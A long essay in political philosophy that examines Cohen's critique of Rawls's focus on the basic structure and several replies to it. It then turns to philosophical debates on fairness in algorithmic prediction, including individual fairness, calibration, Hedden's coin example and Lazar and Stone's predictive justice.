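Cohen offered some evidence that a society's ethos can affect its distribution of income. In 1988 top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. He doubted that the smaller gap had made German managers less productive, and thought it plausible that German attitudes had allowed firms to pay them less without reducing their effort. If so, the lowest-paid workers were better off than they would have been under a more American culture of reward, and Cohen concluded that West Germany had done better by the difference principle as a result. He thought Rawls could not accept this conclusion, because the improvement came from an ethos rather than a law.

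The two ratios don't show that attitudes caused the difference. German law gave employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and unions were strong. Rawls could count both as features of the basic structure. To isolate the effect of an ethos, one would have to compare places with similar laws and different attitudes, or follow pay in one country as attitudes changed and the law stayed the same. Cohen's philosophical point requires only that attitudes alone could produce such a gap, as they surely could to some extent. Two societies with identical laws might then treat their worst-off members very differently, yet they would be equally just under a theory that assesses only laws.

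Cohen distinguishes judging a pattern of choices unjust from blaming the people who make them. This is his reply to the possible objection that his view turns everyone with a good salary into a wrongdoer. A man who grew up when nearly every husband left the housework to his wife may deserve little blame for doing the same, because he would have needed unusual insight to see the injustice and a lot of courage to behave differently in front of his friends. The arrangement was still unjust to his wife, and his choices helped to keep it going. Similarly, a manager who accepts the usual salary in her industry may be taking part in an unjust pattern without being greedier than other people.

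This separation makes Cohen's position more plausible, but it also means he can't rely on blame to change behaviour. He expected an ethos to come from upbringing and shared expectations, which no individual can create alone. His book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) considers what egalitarians should do with their money in an unjust society. Critics have written much less about this question than about his ideas for a just society, according to *If You're an Egalitarian, So What*, even though this is the question that real people face.

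### Estlund on personal prerogatives

Cohen did not expect people to serve the worst off at every moment. He accepted that everyone has a prerogative, or moral permission, to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves badly off people worse off than they need be. Estlund argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept three further reasons for departing from what equality would recommend:

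- Affection. If people may favour themselves, they may surely favour their families and friends.
- Stronger moral duties. Someone who carelessly drives over a rich neighbour's garden ought to repair it, even if she could have spent the time producing free educational software.
- Weaker moral considerations. People may sometimes act on a morally important reason although it does not outweigh the needs of the worst off.

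Estlund gives the example of two brothers, Paul and Peter, who share their family home. Paul earns about $30,000 running a small restaurant and enjoys it. Peter looks after the house, which he finds burdensome, and would like to be a musician. Paul dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area, and if it weren't for Peter, he would gladly do it for about $30,000. But he won't do it for less than $100,000, because only that much would also let Peter pursue music. Paul thinks it would be unfair to take up an even better life while his brother, whose work has long supported them both, stayed behind. It seems harsh to say that Paul's motives make the resulting inequality unjust, since he asks for the money out of fraternity in the literal sense.

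In a second version, Paul is married to Pauline, an accountant who wants to design children's clothes. If justice forbids the higher salary, either Pauline must accept a less fulfilling life than her husband's or Paul must give up medicine to keep the marriage equal. Estlund thinks the first option would fit poorly with Cohen's interest in justice within families. In his less dramatic cases, Carl will do more productive work only if the pay lets him keep his ageing mother at home, and Sara will do so only if she can afford to visit a distant friend as often as he visits her.

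Estlund agrees with Cohen that a just society needs an ethos that condemns unlimited selfishness, and he thinks Rawls's theory already includes one. Unlike Cohen, he thinks a just society would still need incentives, because conscientious people would still ask for unequal pay. Nobody knows how large the resulting inequalities could be, but purely selfish bargaining sets an upper limit if, as he assumes, no other motives would produce more inequality. Below this limit, reasonable citizens may disagree about how much weight to give the worst off, and Estlund thinks a public conception of justice may therefore leave the matter open.

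This also gives Estlund an answer to Cohen's dilemma. He is willing to grant that the market and the family belong to the basic structure. That means only that a society should arrange them to satisfy the two principles. It doesn't settle what should motivate people inside them. Citizens should care about whether the structure is just, but they may properly care about other things too. Rawls had written that the ideal of a just society makes claims on individuals but is not "all controlling".

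Cohen argued in the 1991 lectures that the prerogative of self-interest was unlikely to justify the contrast between luxury and want in existing societies. Estlund replies, correctly, that the relevant question is how much inequality would remain in a society that already satisfied the difference principle. But a defender of Cohen has a better answer. A cleaner may also have an ageing mother or a brother who wants to be a musician, and she has the same permission to favour them. She can't use it to get a higher salary, as Paul can, because many people can do her job and few can do his. Estlund's examples explain why Paul may ask for the money without being selfish, but not why people with equally good reasons should end up with such different incomes. Cohen's objection to incomes that depend on luck still applies to that result.

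The distinction between motives may therefore matter less than it first appears. *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (2005) presents Cohen as objecting to incentives that motivate people in the wrong way. Paul's motive is admirable, but the worst off are as badly off as they would be if he wanted the $100,000 for a boat.

Estlund concludes that the difference principle is less egalitarian than its admirers believe, but he does not use prerogatives to defend great inequality. He thinks liberals should look instead to Rawls's first principle, which guarantees citizens roughly equal political influence. The owner of a television station can drown out poorer citizens even if her wealth benefits them economically. On this view, political liberty might justify a limit on economic inequality without any appeal to an ethos.

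### Williams on publicity

Andrew Williams, in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998), proposes a way to avoid both sides of Cohen's dilemma. The basic structure can include informal institutions, but only if their rules are public. By this he means that people can know in common that the rules apply to them, what the rules require in particular cases, and how far others comply. The law need not enforce the rules. A convention that landlords should not refuse tenants because of their race could pass this test fairly easily, since people know what it forbids and can often detect violations.

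Compliance with Cohen's ethos would be much harder to check. Suppose a surgeon asks for twice the average wage. To tell whether she is complying, her colleagues would need to know how burdensome she finds surgery, what other work she would do, and how much of her permission to favour herself she has already used. She may not know the answers herself. Cohen's allowances for hard work and self-interest make his view less demanding, but they also make compliance harder to verify. If justice consists of public rules, it can't require such an ethos.

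Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that a principle of justice need not be public. He thought Rawls had confused justice with what Cohen called rules of regulation, which a society adopts after taking account of justice, stability, efficiency and the limits of what people can know. It makes sense to require such rules to be public. A speed limit, for example, has to be a number that drivers can read. But a distribution may be unfair even if nobody can write a rule that would prevent it.

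In *Cohen on Rawls*, Johannsen argues that this later claim is connected to Cohen's claim about personal choice. If principles of justice state what is ultimately fair rather than serve as practical guides, they apply to personal choices as well as to institutions. The connection makes Cohen's position more coherent, but it also changes his criticism of Rawls. Rawls wanted principles that citizens could use to settle their claims on one another. If those principles are rules of regulation, it may be reasonable to limit them to institutions, and the two philosophers disagree partly about what to call justice.

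Cohen also argued that people can follow an ethos without precise rules. In Britain during the Second World War, people were expected to do their bit for the war effort. Nobody could say exactly how much each person owed, but the expectation still influenced behaviour, and people could recognise obvious shirkers. The example shows that a vague norm can work, though a war gives people an unusually clear common purpose and a fairly definite end date. It is less clear that the same attitudes could govern salaries for generations.

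One feminist answer to Williams starts from the household. A couple who want to share domestic work fairly must consider who is tired, who slept badly with the baby and who minds cooking more. Outsiders cannot check any of this, and even the couple may disagree about it. If a lack of publicity rules out an egalitarian ethos about wages, it seems to rule out one about housework too, which many people who side with Rawls on wages would want to keep. An egalitarian could also choose a simpler norm. A profession could agree, for instance, that nobody should accept more than three times the national average wage. Such a norm would sometimes treat people with unusually hard jobs unfairly, but it would be about as easy to check as many laws.

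So the publicity objection works best against the exact version of the ethos that Cohen favoured. It does not show that principles of justice never apply to wage demands, since some norms about wages are easy to state and check. But Cohen's defenders cannot simply reply that the difference principle is also hard to verify. Citizens can at least see whether others pay their taxes, while the surgeon's colleagues have no similar way to check whether the surgeon follows the ethos.

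### Lister on reciprocity

Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their share. Suppose that ten surgeons could each earn £200,000 and an ethos asks each to accept £60,000. If one accepts the lower salary and the other nine quietly take the higher one, she bears a cost that they avoid. On Lister's view, she may have no duty to carry on alone. Publicity, the ability of people to check on one another, therefore matters because people need some assurance that others are doing their part.

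Rawls had also linked reciprocity with stability, since people are unlikely to keep complying with rules that others ignore. Lister makes the stronger claim that reciprocity is part of justice itself, if justice is about how members of a society relate to one another as equals. A surgeon who gives up income while her equals exploit her restraint is not in an equal relationship with them, even if she is willing to continue.

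A defender of Cohen could reply that the surgeon owes her duty mainly to the poor, not to other surgeons, and the poor have not failed to do their share. If nine surgeons ignore a patient's need, the patient still has a claim on the tenth. Lister allows that duties owed to third parties as well as to their primary targets may not depend on reciprocity, and that some forms of exploitation may be wrong whatever others do. He denies only that talented people who accept market wages exploit others in this way.

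Even if Lister is right, much of Cohen's criticism remains. Reciprocity may excuse one surgeon from acting alone, but it doesn't show that a society in which all ten hold out for £200,000 is as just as one in which all ten accept less. The need for reciprocity is a reason to create a norm that surgeons can see one another following. Lister's defence of the basic structure objection is therefore partial, as he says. According to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*, he applies the same condition to basic income, global justice and duties to future generations in his later book, and accepts that some results will not appeal to egalitarians who think such duties hold regardless of what others do.

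### The case for treating institutions separately

The replies so far concern what Cohen's ethos requires of people. Other philosophers directly defend Rawls's focus on institutions. Kok-Chor Tan, in a book reviewed in Halliday's *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (2013), renews the case for Rawls's division between principles for institutions and principles for individuals.

Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends the view that justice applies in the first place to institutions, particularly against Cohen. He also denies that Cohen has described the view's consequences correctly. It need not permit people to pursue their interests without restraint, because moral principles other than the difference principle may condemn a selfish negotiator. It also need not lead to only modest redistribution, because a strict tax system may redistribute a great deal.

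For Scheffler, the division also reflects the variety of things people rightly value. A review from the Carnegie Council, an American organisation that publishes on ethics, describes how he assigns equality mainly to the basic structure so that people have room for other commitments. Carl can look after his mother because taxes fund support for strangers. This is a better argument than the claim that people's private choices have no bearing on justice. But it depends on the tax system being effective, and Cohen objects that it can't be fully effective while the people who pay the most tax respond by working less.

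Thomas Pogge, in *On the Site of Distributive Justice* (2000), also defended Rawls's approach against Cohen and the legal philosopher Liam Murphy. Disagreement about how to live also supports Rawls's approach. A monk, a banker and a trade unionist share one tax system and need a common standard for judging it, but they have much less need to agree about what should motivate each of them at work. An ethos strong enough to shape careers would need the support of people whose religions or philosophies rank equality quite differently. Cohen could reply that every society already teaches its members attitudes to money, and that those attitudes are no more neutral than the ethos he proposes.

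Young raised what may be the most serious objection. She agreed with Cohen that a social structure consists of what people do, including what they do outside the law. But she thought his focus on individual choices overlooks the unintended consequences that accumulate from many people's actions. She valued Rawls's focus on structure because it directs attention to those consequences, which she later made central to her account of structural injustice.

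In the earlier example of parents who buy houses near good schools, Cohen's egalitarian ethos would not help much even if every parent held it, because none of them could foresee the effect of a single sale. Similarly, an executive who accepts half her salary helps the worst off only if something, such as a tax or a wage agreement, passes the other half on to them instead of leaving it with the company's shareholders.

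Cohen can accept all this, because he never proposed to replace just laws with good attitudes. In his view, the tax system redistributes and the ethos keeps talented people working when it does. Young's objection is still important, because it shows that an ethos can't be a complete answer to injustice. Even if everyone shares it, people may each do what justice requires of them personally and together produce an unjust result.

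### Murphy's monism

Murphy (1998) makes the most general challenge to Rawls in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, arguing that the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and to individual conduct. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls the two positions dualism and monism. Dualists such as Rawls believe that institutional design and personal conduct need different kinds of fundamental principle, while monists such as Murphy and Cohen reject this.

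Murphy agrees that people should usually pursue justice through institutions. Taxation is more effective than asking everyone to give money away, and it spreads the burden so that no one has to think about equality all the time. But Murphy thinks this division of labour is only practical. A family might leave the cooking to one person and the accounts to another without believing that different moral principles apply to food and money.

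The difference becomes clear when institutions fail. Murphy asks why people should have Rawls's natural duty to promote just institutions but no duty to promote whatever those institutions are for. Suppose a rich woman in an unjust country can spend £10,000 on a campaign for tax reform that will almost certainly fail, or give the money to poor families. If reform matters because poor families need the money, it would be odd for justice to favour the campaign. Rawls might say that she has a separate duty to help people in need, but then her gift would count as charity or mutual aid rather than justice, even though the families are poor because of injustice.

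Monists can answer the case, but they assume that one can describe the purpose of just institutions without mentioning institutions. Those who hold a relational conception of justice, such as Lister, would deny this. On their view, fair taxes matter partly because citizens make rules for one another and owe one another terms they can all accept. A rich woman's gift may relieve poverty without establishing those terms, since the families would still depend on her goodwill and she could stop giving whenever she liked.

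Monism also does not by itself require the egalitarian ethos that Cohen describes. One principle can require very different things of a finance minister and a nurse, because they have different powers and information. Murphy notes that people usually judge how demanding a morality is by the burden it places on those who comply. Institutions can reduce that burden by making sure that others contribute too. A monist therefore has strong practical reasons to want public rules of the kind Williams describes, although these reasons do not make the rules the limits of justice.

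### What survives on each side

None of these replies refutes Cohen's point about necessity. His critics show that the surgeon may sometimes be permitted to refuse to work for less, because of her family, her other duties or her colleagues' behaviour, but not that she is unable to. This is a different justification from the one Rawls relied on, and it doesn't apply to her automatically. She can't tell a poor patient that her salary is what it takes to help the poor, as though she had no part in setting it. Estlund and Scheffler, who both defend Rawls, agree that his theory doesn't permit her to be as selfish as she likes.

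The dilemma succeeds against anyone who limits the basic structure to coercive law on the ground that such law has profound effects. It works less well against Williams, who draws a boundary for a reason other than coercion. But under his boundary, a well-known pay norm that people can check would count as part of the structure, while a private resolution to ask for no more than one needs would not, so the boundary does not simply separate wage demands from institutions.

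Rawls's case for institutions still holds as a claim about the limits of what individuals can do. They can't foresee the accumulated effects of their choices, assure one another that everyone is contributing, or make sure that money they give up reaches the worst off. Because of these limits, institutions have the leading role in any plausible theory, including Cohen's. But the limits don't show that a society with just laws and greedy citizens is as just as it could be.

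Suppose two countries have identical laws, but only the first has a public norm, which its executives follow, limiting their pay to seven times a worker's wage, and the norm makes the worst off there better off. Cohen would call the first country more just. A follower of Rawls who accepts Williams's test can agree, since the norm is part of that country's basic structure. They would still disagree about an executive in the second country who asks for more pay when she could manage well on less. Cohen would say her choice contributes to an injustice, though she may deserve little blame. The follower of Rawls would say that if she has done her part to support fair institutions, any remaining complaint against her belongs to some other part of morality.

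## The view that each decision or prediction must itself be fair

### The refused applicant's complaint

Suppose a bank's software refuses Ruth a loan and grants one to another applicant with the same income, debts and repayment record. Ruth can complain without any theory of a just society. She is asking why the bank treated her worse than someone it had no reason to trust more, not why she earns what she does. Her complaint would stand even if taxes and schools were perfectly just, and if they are unjust, the bank can't answer her by saying so.

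On the view that each decision must itself be fair, software that does an official's work must meet the standard people already apply to officials. A magistrate who jails one defendant and releases another on the same facts wrongs the first, and anyone can see this without knowing how the country distributes wealth. The standard also has a practical advantage, because a bank can correct an unfair refusal this week, whereas better schools might take a generation to change who qualifies for loans. Rawls need not disagree. He thought that officials must treat like cases alike and that associations need principles of their own, though he did not try to work out those principles.

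A mistaken refusal can be fair. Long points out that any procedure based on predictions exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and argues that a fair procedure sets a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to that risk. If a bank lends only to people with at least a 95% chance of repaying, it will refuse ten applicants who each have a 90% chance, though typically nine would have repaid and only one would have defaulted. Whether that is fair depends on how much a refusal harms the nine and how much a default costs the bank.

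Long therefore denies that fairness requires equal false positive rates across groups. When scores are calibrated and base rates differ, a bank can refuse the same share of reliable borrowers in each group only by setting different thresholds. It would then give different answers to people who were equally likely to repay.

Ruth might also say that the bank failed to treat her as an individual. Jorgensen, a philosopher who writes about the use of crime statistics in law enforcement, thinks the right to be treated as an individual is compatible with statistical prediction. On her account, the right requires that citizens be able to anticipate and deliberately avoid the variables the authorities will use. It also rules out using unchosen characteristics, or signs of distributive injustice, as evidence that someone has broken the law. Jorgensen bases the right on a fair distribution of the burdens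 and benefits of the rule of law, so even this individual complaint depends partly on how a society distributes burdens.

### Michelson on collusion and local principles

Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, argues that computer scientists who cite Rawls apply his principles to the wrong kind of thing. Rawls's first principle protects liberties such as freedom of speech, and it is unclear how it would apply to a recidivism score. Critics such as Cohen had objected that Rawls overlooked individual conduct, and Michelson thinks most problems in machine learning are closer to individual conduct than to the work of major institutions. He leaves open whether Rawls's principles could support a fairness metric.

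Michelson prefers theories with different principles for different areas of social life. A developer should first identify the area, such as bail or hiring, then list the harms that could arise there, and only then choose a metric for one of those harms.

Michelson's main example is algorithmic collusion. In 2015 American prosecutors charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers to use a pricing algorithm that kept poster prices high on Amazon. American law prohibits such agreements, but it allows competitors to raise prices in response to each other. Some scholars therefore worry that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement that a prosecutor could challenge. The evidence Michelson cites for this comes from simulations.

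Suppose everyone pays £13 for a poster that would cost £10 in a competitive market. No group pays more than another, so metrics that compare groups detect nothing. Individual fairness holds too, because the sellers treat all customers alike. Michelson calls this a noncomparative harm, meaning that people are worse off than they should be, however others fare. To measure it, he borrows a formula from economists:

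Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit under full collusion. If these are 24, 10 and 30, then Δ is 14/20, or 0.7, which means that profit is 70% of the way from the competitive level to the fully collusive level.

The example shows that a metric can miss an injustice if it only compares people with one another. It is weaker evidence that justice needs principles for local conduct. Prices rise because many algorithms respond to one another, and this can happen even if no single seller does anything wrong. Δ also measures the whole market. Rawls counted competitive markets among the major institutions, and he wanted institutions to correct results that no participant intends. Ruth's refusal would support Michelson's conclusion better, because one bank made the decision and can reverse it.

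### Deciding who counts as similar

Individual fairness is an exact statement of Ruth's complaint. If she and the successful applicant are at distance zero, the bank must give them the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues call their work "decidedly 'local'" because it concerns one classification task at a time. They designed individual fairness for firms that nobody has reason to trust. A firm may pursue any goal, including profit, and from any motive, so long as it satisfies the condition for every pair of people. A standard optimisation method then finds the tool that best serves the firm's goal within that limit.

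A bank that refuses everyone also satisfies the condition, so individual fairness cannot show that anyone ought to get a loan. It shows only that one person should do as well as another, and even this depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose Ruth and the other applicant live in different districts. If the measure ignores addresses, the bank must give them equal chances. If it counts addresses and places the two 0.3 apart, the bank may give one an 80% chance and the other 50%.

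The measure is still hard to obtain. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning it from observed data as ill-posed without further context. The paper uses Bradley–Terry models, which estimate scores from many pairwise comparisons. These models can make a set of comparisons consistent, but someone must still decide whose comparisons should count.

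In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 234 Americans with university degrees about 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants said whether the difference in ratings was fair. Some saw only the criminal records, while others also saw each defendant's race, age or sex.

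People who saw only the records called the difference fair 54% of the time. The figure was 56% with race added, 58% with age and 54% with sex, and none of the differences between these percentages was statistically significant. Of the 66 written comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the different ratings, for instance by saying that a younger person might be less mature. None of the 13 comments that mentioned race used it that way.

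Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the measure should count age and sex and ignore race. The ratings alone could not establish this, and the case for counting age relies partly on American constitutional law, under which courts examine distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex. The participants also split almost evenly on whether similar defendants could fairly receive opposite ratings, so a regulator who wanted to base the measure on public opinion would find little agreement.

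Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the difficulty is worse under structural injustice, which is disadvantage that many people and institutions produce while following mostly accepted rules. They think that algorithms on their own then lack a sufficiently nuanced model of which cases are relevantly similar, so relying on them is procedurally unjust. This criticism concerns how an organisation makes decisions, but it applies only in societies with structural injustice.

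### Binns on individual and group fairness

Many computer scientists believe that individual fairness conflicts with fairness between groups. Suppose an employer adjusts its hiring tool to invite more women to interviews, and a man loses his place to a woman with very similar qualifications. The adjustment seems to improve fairness between groups by treating him unfairly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that whether the man is treated unfairly depends on what the employer counts as similar qualifications.

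Binns gives the example of a college that uses the SAT, an American admissions test. The college decides that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their scores by 100 points on average, so it treats a score of 1500 from group A as equal to 1600 from group B. An applicant from B with 1550 may lose a place to one from A with 1500, and he has no grounds for complaint under individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues allowed for such adjustments. If the groups differ only by those 100 points, the adjustment makes them identical overall, and individual fairness then produces demographic parity.

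Binns concludes that the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and that each answer has both an individual and a group version:

| Why the groups differ | Individual metric | Group metric |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity without adjustment | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Binns is right that the two families of metric need not conflict. But his solution weakens the claim that one can judge a decision regardless of what society is like, because the bank can't choose a measure without a view about what caused people's circumstances.

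In another of Binns's examples, women have worse repayment records than men because bank clerks used to be more lenient when men paid late, and because women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. He would adjust for both. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes the records more accurate, as any impartial official would want. Correcting for unpredictable expenses does not, because some of these women really will pay late, and the bank would be paying for an injustice it may not have caused. Someone who thinks decisions should be fair in themselves can accept the first correction and leave institutions to address the second problem, for instance through child benefit.

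Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. Aristotle thought that general rules could not rightly cover some matters of human conduct. An individually fair tool still applies a general rule, since it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a form of group fairness with very small groups. If a bank's form has no place to record that Ruth missed a payment because she was in hospital, the tool will class her with people who forgot to pay, though a good official could have listened to her explanation.

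### Hedden's coins and rooms

Before the bank refuses Ruth a loan, the software estimates her chance of repaying, and the bank decides how high a chance is enough. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, separates the prediction from the decision and asks what fairness requires of the prediction, which may be fair even if someone uses it unfairly.

Hedden takes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which fairness metrics it fails. He imagines randomly giving each person in a population a coin with its own bias and a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. He then imagines assigning the people at random to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

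Suppose there are 20 people in each room and the coins land heads at exactly the rates marked on them. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75, and 9 of them get heads. The other 8 have coins marked 0.125, and 1 of them gets heads. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6, and 6 of them get heads. The other 10 have coins marked 0.4, and 4 of them get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
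| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People for whom the predictor says heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Correct among predictions of heads (PPV) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
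| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers, so equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity all fail. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. The violations arise because most coins in room A are far from 0.5, which makes them easy to predict, while all the coins in room B are close to it. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since half the people in each room get heads.

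Hedden concludes that none of the ten metrics is a necessary condition of fairness. Even an unrealistic counterexample is enough to show this. He accepts that a real tool's failure on one of these metrics may be evidence of unfairness, for example because the tool relies on a stand-in for race. He also accepts that races differ from rooms because race is tied to a history of oppression and affects how people live.

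The main argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds a practical reason. If a score of 0.7 means an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in another, a bank that can see each person's group has an incentive to treat the two groups differently.

However, calibration can require using group membership to make predictions. Hedden imagines people with unlabelled coins, which have a 0.1 chance of landing heads in room A and a 0.3 chance in room B. Scores can be calibrated only by using each person's room, which many people would consider unfair if the rooms were races. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership.

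Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that fairness requires even calibration. He describes a job market in which past sexism has left more men than women qualified for certain jobs. A man is then more likely to be qualified than a woman who receives the same assessment. Many people, including Lippert-Rasmussen, see no reason of fairness to adjust the assessments so that the same assessment implies the same chance of being qualified for both sexes. It is hard to see why software that sentences or hires people should be held to a different standard. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the standards should match but less sure whether calibration should be required in both cases or in neither.

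Because Hedden separates prediction from decision, he would make an algorithm's predictions fair and accurate and pursue social justice elsewhere where possible. Followers of Rawls may welcome this approach. Hedden draws an analogy with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A government could exempt poor drivers, which complicates the scheme, or keep the charge simple and cut their income tax. Hedden prefers the tax cut, but he admits that pursuing justice elsewhere may not be possible. A company that sells scoring software can't change the tax system, and in some cases it should then modify a fair predictor to prevent harm.

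### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone. Someone could establish the coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a bank cannot lend to one applicant a thousand times, so it relies on what other borrowers did. Similarly, an insurer might base a driver's premium on her own accidents or on those of other people her age. They think that judging a person by other people's behaviour is wrong to some degree, because it fails to treat her as an individual, although the benefits may justify it. Part of the justification might be that the harm from errors is distributed proportionately among groups, which a metric such as equalized odds might measure. They claim only that Hedden has not ruled this out.

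A second version of Hedden's case weakens the objection. He imagines a calibrated tool that predicts loan defaults from people's features, some of which result from past injustice. Organisers assign these people to rooms by lot. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if its makers trained it on other people's records. If the same gap between races would worry us, the reason must have more to do with race than with where the data came from.

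### Predictive justice

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone develop this thought in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They argue that predictions are subject to moral standards of their own, which they call predictive justice. A model is just in this sense only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for systematically advantaged ones. In their 2023 conference handout for the paper, they reject both the view that engineers should forget abstract criteria and build just societies and the view that engineers should care only about a model's performance and leave social costs to policymakers.

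Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of an advantaged group and 75% of a disadvantaged one. If better data would change these rates to 89% and 83%, the present model is unjust. If the only available change would produce 70% and 76%, the gap does not by itself make the model unjust. The principle does not specify exactly how large a gain for one group justifies a given loss for the other, so cases in between require judgment. Unlike equalized odds, it gives the bank no reason to make predictions less accurate for the advantaged group merely to close the gap.

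Lazar and Stone give priority to disadvantaged groups because they think unjust societies tend to collect data and design instruments around people who are better off. Software that watches students during exams may work worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Improving performance for such groups helps remedy this injustice and avoids adding to it. A gap in performance is worse if it was avoidable, if its cause was unjust, or if a powerful organisation such as a state endorses the model.

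Lazar and Stone reply that in Hedden's example an innocent statistical fact fully explains the difference between the rooms, neither room has suffered injustice, and nothing depends on the predictions. They think the case begins to seem unfair if people play repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and more so if there is also systematic injustice. Suppose each wrong prediction of heads costs someone £10. After 100 rounds with the same people and coins, room A would have lost about £3,000 and room B about £4,000.

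Adding money to the example may not be enough to make it unfair. Hedden considered adding payoffs and still saw no unfairness to people because of their room, and he could say that the people in room B were unlucky. But suppose the organisers measured the coins in room A carefully and those in room B carelessly, because they had never taken much interest in the people there. The 0.6 on ten of room B's coins is an average, and proper measurement would have shown that six of them nearly always land heads and four nearly always land tails. The scores are still calibrated, but the people in room B have a good complaint, because the organisers could have predicted their results much better. Lazar and Stone's principle captures this complaint, while calibration does not. This does not refute Hedden, who doubted that calibration was sufficient for fairness, but it shows that the absence of such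 neglect in his example matters.

### Why keep prediction separate from decisions?

Lazar and Stone care about injustice in society, and they agree that just outcomes and procedures matter more than predictive justice. But they give reasons for treating predictive justice as a separate standard rather than judging a model only by its social results.

One argument for this view is that the alternative makes justification circular. A bank justifies refusing Ruth a loan by saying that she is unlikely to repay. If engineers had adjusted her score to produce a better overall pattern of lending, the score would depend on which decisions they wanted, so the bank could no longer use it as independent support for those decisions. Engineers who work this way might also come to build predictions merely to serve political ends.

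The other reason is that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. A legislature might have decided how much risk lenders should take with disadvantaged borrowers, and a hidden change in the scores could reverse that decision without a vote. The argument is weaker where no democratic body has considered the question and the choice is between an engineer's judgment and a sales manager's.

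Lazar and Stone therefore suggest that engineers test a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it. Testing one threshold is not enough, because which of Hedden's rooms has the higher false positive rate depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. At 0.7, it is still 30% in room A but zero in room B, because nobody there has a high enough score. At 0.3, it is 30% in room A and 100% in room B.

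### How far predictive justice depends on society

Applying Lazar and Stone's principle requires knowing which groups are disadvantaged, so the same model, with the same errors, could be just in one country and unjust in another. The principle can still be about predictions rather than society. Whether a remark is an insult depends on the history of the people who hear it, but the remark is still what insults them. Under the principle, one model can also be unjust while another in the same society is not, if only the first performs worse than it needs to for disadvantaged people.

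How much a model's effects matter is harder to settle. According to the abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, unequal performance can justify moral criticism of a model "independently of its downstream effects". This fits the argument that engineers should remedy a past injustice in their data. It fits less well with the argument that bad predictions help to sustain injustice, which is an effect, or with the reply to Hedden, which relies partly on what is at stake. Lazar and Stone could say that they mean the effects of particular decisions. An engineer could then judge a model without knowing which loans the bank will refuse, but would still need some idea of how such models affect people.

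*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) takes the opposite view, that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness, which arises only when someone uses the model in a way that changes what happens to people. Hedden mentions a case that suggests otherwise. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, hosted a dinner at a private club on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden thinks there would be something objectionable about her belief that Franklin was staff even if she had never acted on it.

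Software has no beliefs, so the comparison applies most directly to the people who rely on it. A bank that accepts a careless estimate of Ruth as its own view of her is like the woman who took Franklin for a member of staff. This helps to explain why Lazar and Stone think it matters who endorses a model. It also makes predictive justice partly a standard for agents. But the principle compares groups, and a model can serve Ruth's group as well as possible and still be wrong about her. She still needs something like individual fairness to complain that the bank treated her differently from someone just like her.

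Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti argue in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) that predictive justice also overlooks a difference in evidence. They compare two ways to direct police patrols. One tool uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen, while the other uses evenly distributed cameras to respond to crimes in progress. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more unnecessary stops. The first tool seems less fair, but both operate in the same unjust society, so Loi and colleagues say Lazar and Stone's principle cannot explain the difference.

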